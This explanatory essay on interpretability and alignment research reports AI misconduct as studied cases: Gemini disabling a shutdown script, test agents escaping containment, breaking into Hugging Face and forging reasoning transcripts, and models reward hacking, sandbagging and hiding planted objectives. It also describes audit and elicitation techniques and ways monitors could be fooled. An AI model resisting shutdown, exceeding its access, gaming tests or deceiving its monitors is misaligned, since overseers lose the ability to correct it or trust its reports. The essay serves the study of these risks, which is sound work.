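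Researchers can still fool themselves this way. A lie detector might score perfectly on a benchmark by catching models that write "I should lie now", yet miss every model that lies more carefully. The team therefore tells researchers to keep asking how success at the task could fail to advance the goal. It also allows for research driven by curiosity, but recommends pausing after about two weeks to check whether an idea leads to a testable prediction.

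The team also wants researchers to try the simplest method first. It took this approach when it found Gemini 2.5 Pro resisting shutdown. The model was solving maths problems and had been informed that its machine would shut down before it could finish them all. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after being explicitly asked to allow the shutdown.

The researchers read Gemini's written reasoning, which suggested that the model was confused by two instructions it couldn't both obey, though its behaviour looked like self-protection. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority over the maths, Gemini complied every time. They had planned to use tools for looking inside the model if necessary, but didn't need them. The explanation is convincing for Gemini because it predicted what changing the prompt would do. It may not cover other models, since the research group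 Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction.

In a companion post, Google DeepMind makes this kind of investigation a main purpose of interpretability. If a model puts a security hole in important code, its developer needs to know whether it was scheming or confused. Scheming would justify an alarm and expensive repairs, but whoever approves them will want strong evidence. The team calls the aim "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". It is far easier to show that a model had a bad motive once than to show that it never has one.

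The second purpose is monitoring. A probe takes very little computation to run, because the model has already computed the activity that the probe reads. A company could run one on everything a model does and send only the suspicious cases to a slower system or a person.

### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that over the previous year Anthropic's team had moved away from concentrating on the long-term goal of reverse engineering models completely. It now put more weight on research that could affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

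One reason is that written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what a model is doing. Developers have relied on reading this reasoning, as DeepMind did with Gemini. But Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If models write down less of their reasoning, monitors that read only text will miss more of it. Anthropic therefore wants monitors that inspect a model's internal activity.

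Another reason is that models have started to cause incidents. Claude and other models have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Lindsey sees a growing need for forensic investigation, root-cause analysis and "legible public communication about ...". Investigators often need to know what a model was thinking when it acted, or what in its situation led it to act.

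The third reason is that the team wants to predict what a round of training will do. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, so an effort to shape Claude's character may change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The team still does basic research on how models think and generalise.

Circuit diagrams were for other researchers, but an explanation of an incident also has to satisfy customers, officials and the public, who mostly can't check it. Explaining incidents brings Anthropic closer to what regulators and militaries ask for. The EU's Court of Justice wants a company to explain the principles it actually applied to a person's data, and AI Forge asks researchers to trace failures to their causes. The problem Slack and colleagues exposed in credit applies here too, because a company that explains its own model's misconduct chooses both the method and what to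 publish.

Some methods are also moving from AI labs to regulated firms. *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026) is an interview with two Barclays analysts about how they use mechanistic interpretability to monitor AI. Banks that needed a list of reasons for each refused loan now also have to supervise language models.

### The July break-in, and OpenAI's interest in Goodfire

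The most conspicuous incident of 2026 happened in July, when AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were trying to find out how to cheat on the test without getting caught.

James Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, examined the evidence available to investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, who spent six days at OpenAI. They relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning. But the agents had researched ways to alter those transcripts, and METR found small successful alterations in roughly 7% of the ones it evaluated. It couldn't rule out better forgeries it had missed. METR also couldn't question the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

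Henry points out that METR's 91-page report never uses the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic". This suggests that the public explanation is based almost entirely on what the agents wrote, though it doesn't prove that nobody looked inside the model. A reading of their internal activity would have been harder for the agents to forge.

The incident is weaker evidence that OpenAI needed such a reading to catch the agents. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running. So ordinary monitoring might have been enough to stop the attack, even if not to explain it.

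Goodfire, an interpretability startup whose investors include Anthropic, responded with a way to monitor models for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Its *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) cites the July incident as an extreme case. Goodfire's researchers found a clear internal signal that accompanies the cheating and trained probes to detect it while the model is running. The company also investigates the causes of unwanted behaviour. In September, Ai2, a research institute that releases its models and training data openly, described how Goodfire had traced such behaviour in a model back to individual training examples and tested repairs.

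The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times during the summer, while OpenAI staff were rushing to understand why the company's AI had caused security breaches. *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* (2026), also from The Information, reports that the two companies discussed an acquisition or a partnership, and that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire.

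The company's $5 billion price is 125 times what Open Philanthropy planned in 2025 to spend on all 21 of its areas of AI safety research, though a company's price isn't a research budget. Companies that need explanations for their own incidents can evidently outbid the charities that supported the field when it was small.

On 16 November OpenAI gave Goodfire a different role, as an outside assessor. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, 2026) names Goodfire, METR, Apollo Research and Transluce to evaluate the alignment of OpenAI's models and the company's safeguards and monitoring. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the scheme falls short of Altman's September promise to give outsiders the same access as employees.

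Goodfire is in an awkward position because it will be judging a company that has considered buying it, and one of its investors is that company's main rival. OpenAI has at least anticipated such problems, since its rules for the scheme cover disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods.

### Evidence or release dates?

The labs may have changed direction because they learned what works. They may also have done so because companies that release new models every few months want research that helps with the next one.

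The comparisons with probes and steering support the first explanation, as does the fact that people without a product to release reached similar conclusions. Open Philanthropy had voiced similar doubts in early 2025, and Google DeepMind credits several outside researchers with making the case for pragmatism before it did. The DeepMind team also denies that it had to prove itself useful to Google, but this is weak evidence because few employees would say otherwise in public. The philanthropies' views aren't entirely independent of the labs' either, because the philanthropies read the labs' results and consult the same experts.

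The second explanation fits the choice of problems. Anthropic did the Sonnet 4.5 study and used its natural language autoencoders in audits before a release. Google DeepMind attributes part of Lindsey's success to being among the first people to see inside each new model and having access to private training records. Researchers in that position will naturally run into the problems of the next release.

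Forecasts of AI progress can also create deadlines, as product schedules do. DeepMind's researchers think there is a real chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) within two to five years, and they particularly value work that would be useful before then. A charity with the same forecast would be in just as much of a hurry. The researchers would want quick feedback even if AGI were 20 years away, because they don't trust long projects without milestones.

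The evidence explains why labs moved away from SAEs better than it explains why they turned to monitoring and investigation. A researcher who sees a probe outperform an SAE could reasonably look for a better way to decompose networks. Choosing to work on monitors and incident reports instead also depends on which problems she thinks are urgent, and many of those problems have come from the companies' own releases and accidents. They can still matter for alignment, since a model that behaves well only because it recognises a test is very close to the case that worried Olah in 2021, before any company had seen it in a product.

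### The case for the long programme

Some researchers think the field is giving up on full understanding too soon. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one critic argues that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity, and that nobody can plan them by asking what will have an impact within ten years. He asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict the uses of their theories before inventing them. Another commenter replies that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements, and that these can substantially reduce the risk from AI even if nobody ever understands intelligence from first principles.

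Newton and Darwin are also a biased sample, since we remember few of the people whose curiosity led nowhere. But the critic has a point about incentives. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, develops it. Research on a model's internals is expensive, and under the pragmatic approach it has to compete on measured tasks with cheap methods that don't look inside the model. The work that does best on those tasks survives, but it may not be the work that produces the most understanding. The post's example is natural language autoencoders, which give readable descriptions of a model's internal activity but don't let anyone trace which part of the activity led to which words.

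Olah's reason for pursuing full understanding is still the strongest, though: developers need a way to find problems nobody has thought of. A probe for reward hacking needs examples of reward hacking, so someone must already know what to look for. In 2021, Anthropic's researchers also hoped to anticipate problems in models not yet built. Monitors can't do that, however accurate and cheap to run they are. DeepMind's own finding that SAEs are most useful for finding the unexpected suggests that this hope had some basis.

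Google DeepMind accepts some of this. It wants part of the field to continue basic science, and describes full reverse engineering as one bet among several. Its argument is about which project the next researcher should choose, and it thinks too many researchers already prefer intellectually satisfying ones. A long-time sceptic commenting on the same post goes much further, calling the disappointing outcome "entirely foreseeable" and blaming a culture that deferred to Olah for years.

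Researchers are still revising their basic picture of how networks store concepts, so it is hard to say that the long programme has gone as far as it can. They turned to SAEs because single neurons seemed unreadable. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), testingthewaters reviews two recent posts in which Goodfire argues that neurons are more readable than people had assumed. In one experiment, removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in part of a model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. Goodfire also found that most neurons had a single identifiable function. If this holds generally, the field may have spent years building elaborate tools for a problem that was smaller than it looked. But testingthewaters notes that outsiders can't tell whether it holds for the leading companies' models, because their designs are secret.

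## What alignment needs an explanation to do

Suppose a company gives 10,000 test tasks to each of two AI models that write and maintain software. Both models finish the tasks and leave the security checks on, even when switching them off would be quicker. One model, the helper, leaves them on because its goal is to do what its users intend. The other, the performer, has the goal of finishing as fast as possible. It has learned that evaluators penalise it for switching the checks off, so it works out whether it is being tested before it decides, and it switches them off on a customer's real server.

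Here, a model "wants" a result if its computations steer towards that result across many situations, whether or not it feels anything. Claude Sonnet 4.5's perfect test score fell when Anthropic suppressed its recognition of tests, which suggests that a model that performs for tests is plausible.

### Why more tests may not separate them

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, treats this as a problem in statistics. Let *D* be any set of results that the company's tests could produce. No test can distinguish the two models if

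$$P_{\text{helper}}(D)=P_{\text{performer}}(D)\quad\text{for every }D$$

He proves that if a model can respond to signs of a test, good behaviour in a finite number of tests doesn't identify the model's aim. It only shows that the model belongs to the group of models that behave well when tested, which includes the performer.

Passing the tests is still good news. Suppose the company initially thinks a model has a 70% chance of being a helper, a 10% chance of being a performer, and a 20% chance of being a careless model that would fail the tests. A perfect score rules out the careless model, which raises the chance of a helper to 87.5% and the chance of a performer to 12.5%. A helper remains seven times as likely as a performer, as it was before the tests.

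The starting estimate therefore matters a lot. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document written for Anthropic's staff, calls most current language models "pretty well aligned". Someone who agrees will find a perfect score more reassuring than someone who expects performers to be common.

To show that such models can exist, Santos-Grueiro trained a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when the prompt contained explicit signs of an evaluation. Its behaviour changed when prompts only implied one. Ordinary training was enough to produce this, though the experiment doesn't show that any company's product works this way.

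The proof needs a model that can tell tests from real use. If the tests looked exactly like a customer's server, the performer would have nothing to go on. But a tester can also miss bad behaviour because it is rare, a problem that *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) analyses. If a model misbehaves only in a situation that makes up a fraction ε of the tests, the chance that *m* random tests all miss it is

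$$(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

If a situation comes up once in 100,000 requests, 10,000 tests have about a 90% chance of missing it. At the same rate, a product that handles ten million requests a day would encounter it about 100 times a day. The paper proves that a tester can't escape this limit by choosing each test based on earlier results. If only a secret key triggers the bad behaviour, a tester with realistic computing power but no key can't distinguish the safe model from the unsafe one. Reading the model's internal activity gets past these limits if it detects the right thing.

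### What an explanation would have to do

The company might ask each model why it left a security check on. Both could answer that the customer needs the protection, but only the helper would be giving its real reason. An explanation therefore has to be faithful to the model's actual reasons, because either model could give a plausible one.

Faithfulness is hard to check here because nobody can observe what a model believes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore used an indirect check on their natural language autoencoders, which put a model's internal activity into words. They rewrote test prompts to be more realistic and found that readings such as "this is a test" became less frequent, as they should if the readings track the model's belief.

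Even a correct reading of that kind wouldn't distinguish the helper from the performer, since the helper may notice tests too. But only the performer's behavior depends on recognizing the test. If researchers suppressed that recognition, the performer would switch the checks off, while the helper would still leave them on.

The explanation also has to let someone correctly predict what the model will do in situations where nobody has tested it. A feature attribution method might provide a valuable clue by showing that the performer's choice depended partly on a made-up customer name that gave the test away. But if the altered prompts that the method tries still look like tests, the performer will behave well on all of them and the method won't reveal the clue. The company would then be like the loan applicant whose reasons were the same under two different credit models.

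So far the company has asked only about security checks, because somebody thought of them, but the performer might also delete records of its mistakes. An explanation should reveal problems that nobody thought to look for, which is why Olah wanted to audit whole networks. Amodei makes a similar point about jailbreaks. A huge number are possible, and developers can discover that one exists only by finding it.

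A model that only acts helpful also gains if its examiners believe it is helpful, so an explanation has to hold up when the model has an incentive to look good. Training can create that incentive even if the model has no secret plan. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that when developers train AI systems on human approval, the remaining mistakes tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. They cite company figures for coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of cases.

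Finally, the explanation has to work when the model knows more than its examiner. If the model writes code that no engineer at the company understands, it may know of a flaw that none of them could find. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, who described alignment as still "on easy mode" while models weren't really superhuman. Two other researchers quoted there also expect the hardest problems to come with systems smarter than people.

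### The diamond in the vault

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls this last problem eliciting latent knowledge. Christiano, Cotra and Xu's *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021) illustrates it with the example of an AI system that guards a diamond by operating a vault full of machinery.

The system's predictor takes a plan and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out plans whose videos look good to them. Many plans are too complicated for a person to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond and then feed the camera a false picture. The predictor must represent the tampering somehow to predict the picture so accurately, but a person watching the video sees only a diamond on its pedestal.

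The obvious remedy is to train an extra component, the reporter, to answer questions using the predictor's internal activity. People can check its answers only when they know what happened, so they could train it on easy cases and hope that its answers stay honest on hard ones. But two very different reporters would answer all the easy cases correctly: a "direct translator", which puts what the predictor knows into human terms, and a "human simulator", which works out what a person watching the video would believe.

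| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it openly | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the picture | Diamond | No | Yes |

The reporters disagree only in the last case, which people can't mark. Like the performer, the human simulator is right whenever someone can check. If people make mistakes when marking the easy cases, training will favour the human simulator, because it copies those mistakes.

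More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to depend on adding cameras faster than the system finds ways around them. They also expect difficulties in translating between the predictor's concepts and human ones. The predictor may represent only what is at each point in space, with no concept of "in the vault". That case is simple, since a program can look up where the diamond is. Translation would be harder for a concept that has no such neat counterpart in the model.

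ARC designs for the worst case, so it rejects a training method if it can describe one plausible model on which the method fails. Its argument shows that training on easy questions isn't guaranteed to produce an honest reporter, but not that the method usually fails. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter the training would find.

A follow-up, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, tries to distinguish the cases by the predictor's internal reasons for predicting that a diamond will be visible. Normally, it predicts this because the diamond will be there. A prediction made for a different reason could be flagged, even if nobody can translate that reason into human terms.

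### Four ideas of explanation against the requirements

The ratings in the table apply to what hospitals, lenders, DARPA and AI labs meant by an explanation. A particular method may do better or worse than the idea behind it.

| Requirement | Reasons that let a doctor accept or reject advice | Lawful reasons for a decision | Understanding that gives an operator appropriate trust | An account of mechanism |
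|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Not necessarily: a doctor may accept advice because of a reason the model never used. | Yes, in little detail: the law requires the reasons the system actually used. | Indirectly: a false account may lead the operator to a wrong prediction. | Yes: researchers can change the supposed mechanism and see whether the output changes. |
| Covers untested situations | No: it concerns the patient in front of the doctor. | No: one applicant's reasons don't settle how the model treats the next. | Partly: she should be able to predict new missions, but she learns from old ones. | In principle: a mechanism implies behaviour on new inputs, if the account is complete enough. |
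| Reveals unsought problems | Sometimes: doctors found the asthma rule by reading a whole model, not one piece of advice. | Rarely: an applicant may spot a wrong fact, but she sees only her own case. | Partly: a surprising action can lead her to a fault. | In principle: an auditor may come across a mechanism she didn't expect. |
| Holds up if the model gains by looking good | No: persuasive reasons win acceptance whether or not they are true. | No: the law can punish a lender that misleads, but the notice can't expose a model that does. | No: a performer earns her trust by behaving well whenever she watches. | Better: faking internal activity seems harder than faking words. |
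| Works if the model knows more | No: the doctor checks the advice against what she knows. | No: the reasons must be simple enough for an ordinary applicant. | No: she can't reliably predict a plan she can't follow. | Unclear: someone still has to translate what the model knows. |

Of the three ideas of explanation designed for users, DARPA's comes closest to what alignment needs, because a prediction can turn out to be wrong. But only predictions about unwatched behaviour would expose a model that behaves well only when it is watched. Explaining a model's mechanism looks best, although two of the favourable entries for it hold only "in principle".

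### Whether only mechanism will do

Some researchers conclude that alignment requires explaining a model's internal mechanisms. A model that is trying to help and one that is only pretending to can behave the same way, and a model could also fake what it writes about itself. Developers also need to understand the mechanisms to fix the problems they find. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) imagines a tester who gets bomb-making instructions from a model by threatening it with deletion. The tester knows that the safeguard failed, but not which part failed or how to improve it. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* compares AI developers who see no need for theories to structural engineers who see no need for models of wind shear.

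The weakest premise is that information from inside a model is useful only if it describes a mechanism. Santos-Grueiro concludes only that testers need something beyond inputs and outputs. Suppressing a model's recognition that it is being tested, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5, could separate the helper from the performer without explaining the mechanism. In the vault example, a truthful "no" would be enough to reject the plan, even if nobody could explain how the thief fooled the camera.

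Repairing a model doesn't always require knowing the mechanism either. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' readings suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers, without tracing a circuit, to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in other languages.

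An explanation of a model's mechanism can also be plausible but wrong. A commenter on *Interpretability is becoming increasingly uninterpretable* describes reading the connections in a small language model and concluding that it had learned the grammar of brackets and quotation marks. A few test sentences showed that it was following simpler patterns, such as attending to the latest bracket without tracking how many were open. The commenter recommends asking whether a claim makes a prediction that could fail, whichever tool produced the claim.

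### Nanda's case for several imperfect checks

In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, a post written in a personal capacity, Nanda argues against his earlier view that interpretability is the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. He uses "highly reliable" to mean something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He accepts that a model's internal processes would be harder for it to fake than its words. But he thinks interpretability has problems as deep as those of behavioural tests, and that people who rightly distrust the tests have not been critical enough of interpretability.

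It is hard to prove a negative, so Nanda's team would rather look for proof that a model has a bad motive than proof that it has none. Nanda asks how much of a model researchers would need to understand before they could rule out deception, whether 90%, 99% or 99.99%.

One commenter replies that people who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part, without the rest, where deception might hide. Another agrees in principle but knows of no explanation that accounts for more than about 20–50% of even the tiny part of a model it describes. The first commenter also assumes that pieces which look harmless separately stay harmless in combination.

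Nanda therefore wants to use interpretability alongside other methods. "We need a portfolio of different things", he told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. Suppose one check uses a model's written reasoning, another uses its internal activity, and each misses one performer in ten. Together they miss only one in a hundred if their failures are unrelated, but still one in ten if both miss the same performers.

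Nanda's argument is weakest where it needs checks that fail for different reasons. Bowkis and colleagues think that combining related pieces of evidence is one of the hardest judgements in alignment research, because the pieces often share methods, assumptions and researchers' biases. Nanda's pessimism is also a forecast about research, and he admits he can't predict what large numbers of AI researchers might discover.

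### The case for relying on behaviour

*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* argues that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they could probably do better without it, especially countering deception. Nanda suggests ways to test a model besides setting it more tasks, such as asking many copies of it the same questions while they can't coordinate, or editing its written reasoning to include the conclusion that it isn't being tested.

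A commenter on his post works on AI control, the design of safeguards that hold even against a model trying to defeat them. The commenter prefers to rely on what a model can't do. If neither the helper nor the performer can switch off a security check, the company can use either without knowing which it has. The commenter also doubts that evidence from inside a model would convince other people that the model is deceptive. A manager would probably find a log of the performer switching off a check on a real server more persuasive than a reading from a probe.

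This view assumes that, as models become more capable, developers can keep building tests that the models mistake for real situations and barriers that the models can't get around. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can safely give an advanced model a real opportunity to cause serious harm and watch what it does. Another commenter on Nanda's post suspects that questioning works well on experimental models partly because their makers haven't trained them heavily to sound friendly. Companies do train their products that way, so a product's internal activity may be a better guide than its answers.

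### Whether operators need to understand the system

Even a perfect alarm is useful only if someone acts on it, so some researchers treat people's understanding as an alignment need in its own right. Bowkis and colleagues consider a future in which AI systems do most alignment research while people judge the results and allocate resources, much as a funding body does with grants. Those people would have to decide whether to release a model based on arguments they hadn't produced and might not be able to follow.

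*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists a paper by Been Kim, John Hewitt, Nanda and others that proposes "agentic interpretability" as a strategy against gradual disempowerment, the possibility that people will lose control of society little by little as they hand decisions to AI. This could happen even if no model were a performer, because a company full of helpers could still reach a point where nobody on the staff understood its work well enough to change course.

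The weakest premise is that people who feel they understand a system are better at catching a bad one. An operator who had studied the performer through all 10,000 tests would have a detailed but mistaken idea of it, and would probably trust it more than a newcomer would. In the vault, an honest reporter would protect the diamond better than a guard who was an expert on the video. But when the reporter answers "no", the guard still has to decide whether to reject one plan or shut down the system. To decide, she needs to know why the system proposed a plan that would lose the diamond.

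## How existing explanation methods do on alignment tasks

Researchers can test whether an explanation exposes a hidden flaw only if they already know what the flaw is. They therefore plant one in a model, hide it from the people or AI agents who inspect the model, and see whether an explanation method helps these inspectors find it. They call such models "model organisms", by analogy with the mice and fruit flies that biologists study.

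The early tests used image classifiers, and most of the methods they covered were heat maps or other local explanations.

### Heat maps that hardly depend on the model

If a heat map describes a model, it should change when the model does. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this at Google by replacing a classifier's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, until none were left. Maps from two popular methods, guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM, stayed the same throughout. An edge detector, which traces the outlines in a picture without using a model, produced very similar images.

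Plain gradient maps passed the test. They show how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, so they depend on the weights. Other methods changed, but in a way that a viewer could easily miss. One of them multiplies the gradient at each pixel by the pixel's brightness. In a model that only adds up weighted pixels, the gradient is simply the weight, so an invented image of four pixels works out like this:

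| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Learned weights | 2 | 3 | −1 | 4 |
| Map of the trained model | 0 | 3 | −1 | 0 |
| Random weights | −3 | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| Map of the random model | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 |

The signs flip, but both maps are blank where the image is black and coloured where it is bright. With a real photograph of a bird, a viewer would see its outline in both maps and might conclude that both networks had recognised it.

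*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the result depends on the task. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object for a trained model and gave a visibly different map for a random one. So the method can reveal something about a model. But when a photograph has one central object, a user can't tell from a sensible-looking map whether it reflects the model.

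### Cues and triggers that nobody mentioned

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) set a harder task. They pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of one age group in the training data, so that the network learned to recognise the group by its tag. Other networks learned to rely on a striped pattern or a blurred background.

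Heat maps usually highlighted the tag on X-rays that had one. On X-rays without a tag, they gave no clear sign that anything was wrong with the network. They also tended to highlight the tag when the network didn't use it, which would have led an engineer to reject a sound network.

The group then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for use. Answers ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). These are the median answers for classifiers that relied on a planted cue:

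| Explanation | People with no warning | People warned about possible cues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Score for how much the model relies on a named concept | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people less enthusiastic about the flawed model, but only those who had both a warning and the concept scores opposed it. Concept scores work only for concepts the user thinks to name, so they can't reveal a problem nobody has thought of. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It proposes another way to compare explanations and argues that some may reveal unknown cues, though a person would still have to notice the difference.

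Heat maps also need an image that already contains the cue. Feature synthesis avoids this by generating images that make the network give a chosen output. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested both approaches on a classifier with 12 planted triggers, one of which made it answer "cicada" when a picture contained a fork. Most of the 16 attribution methods tested struggled to mark a trigger better than an edge detector did, even when the trigger was in plain view.

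Synthesis methods got better results with less information. For each of nine methods, 100 people looked at the pictures it had produced and tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would have been right 12.5% of the time. The best methods easily beat that rate, but none helped people succeed more than half the time on average, and none worked when the trigger was the visual style of a whole image. The best results came from methods that researchers had adapted from work on attacking networks to help people find a network's faults. The funding came from the Future of Life Institute, the Stanford Existential Risk Initiative and Open Philanthropy, rather than from hospitals or lenders.

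### The same check on sparse autoencoders

Researchers have since tried the random-weights test on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which were meant for studying a network's insides. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that SAEs for language models with random weights scored about as well in many settings as SAEs for trained models, both at rebuilding the model's activity and at producing features that another AI system could label.

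*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomised the SAE instead of the model. SAEs with largely frozen random parts came within about 6% of ordinary SAEs at reconstructing the model's activations, and their features were as easy to label.

However, *SAEBench* (2025) found that SAEs trained on a real model clearly beat those trained on one with random weights on most measures that use known answers, such as whether a few features can identify a given concept. This suggests that SAE features do contain something the model has learned, though a feature's readable label is no better evidence of that than a heat map that outlines the bird in an image.

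### Audits of language models

For the 2025 exercise at Anthropic that Amodei described, Marks and colleagues planted an objective in a language model by training it to exploit biases in the system that scored its answers and to conceal that it was doing so. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), and Amodei says some of the successful teams used interpretability tools. This is the most encouraging result from a blinded test, but it concerns a single model. There was also no model without a planted flaw for comparison, so the exercise couldn't show how often the same methods would raise a false alarm.

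In one technique from that game, the auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. This doesn't involve looking inside the model. A model trained to keep a secret as the assistant may not keep it when writing as someone else.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, compared tricks of this kind with tools that examine a model's internals. They trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it, then had a smaller AI model guess what it was. SAEs helped the guesser, as did the logit lens, which shows what words a model would produce if its computation stopped partway through. But two simpler tricks did best. In one, the model writes the user's side of the conversation, and in the other, called prefilling, the auditor writes the opening words of the model's answer, such as "My secret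 is". These tricks succeeded more than 90% of the time on two of the three kinds of secret.

Human teams can audit a model only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent to do the audits, since they could run it repeatedly. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring a country's interests, and trained them not to confess. The agent chatted with each model, used one extra tool and submitted ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess was right.

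| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None, only ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Model continues raw text, with many varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Model writes the user's messages, with many varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with many varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries from an automated behavioural test | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the three best set-ups, another AI model wrote the varied prompts. Without that help, the same techniques were no better than ordinary chat. SAEs and the logit lens added little for any type of model. The activation oracle was one of the two best internal tools, but it didn't beat good prompting. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) describes it as a copy of the model that has learned, from about a million examples, to answer questions about another copy's internal activity. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen,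 Chua and colleagues, 2025) reports that it matches or beats earlier interpretability methods in audits, which is consistent with these results.

Internal tools helped with some models. When models had learned the behaviour from documents about it and had fairly weak training against confession, five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. In one such model, which was biased about a policy question, SAEs raised the agent's successes from one in 16 runs to eight, and varied prefilling raised them to 15. No tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points on the hardest models, which had learned the behaviour from examples and had the stronger training against confession. Of the 56 models, these are probably the closest to one that hides its aim well.

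The agent sometimes didn't use the evidence it had. In one model, SAE features pointed to the format of programming tests, which was directly relevant to the hidden behaviour, but the agent kept asking general questions about code. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards. A stronger model might use more of the evidence, and it might also learn more from ordinary chat.

### A blinded contest that the auditors lost

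The UK AI Security Institute ran a harder contest on sandbagging with Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI. A model sandbags when it does worse on a test than it could. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five models. Two sandbagged unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team could give any of the five odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

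The blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes that detect deception. It caught one of the two sandbagging models, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three models that were not sandbagging. Labelling every model as not sandbagging would have classified three of the five correctly, compared with the team's one.

Transcripts caused much of the difficulty. The sandbagging models had learned to imitate a weaker model, so their mistakes looked natural, while the odd habits of models that weren't sandbagging looked suspicious. The probes did better, correctly indicating deception in one sandbagging model across many tests. But double negatives also triggered them, and the team couldn't tell which positive results to trust.

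The blue team then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single test question with its correct answer restored a sandbagger's full performance. Because the same training sometimes also improved a model that wasn't sandbagging, the team still classified only two of the five correctly. A developer who only wants to know what a model can do could use this training without first working out whether the model is sandbagging.

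Once the answers were known, the two teams jointly tried SAEs and other methods. Some looked promising, but the teams found no strong evidence that these would have won the game. The contest had only one blue team and ten models, counting a practice round, so it can't give reliable error rates. It does show that auditors can be confidently wrong about models without the behavior they were looking for, which the other audits had mostly not tested.

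### Teaching models to report on themselves

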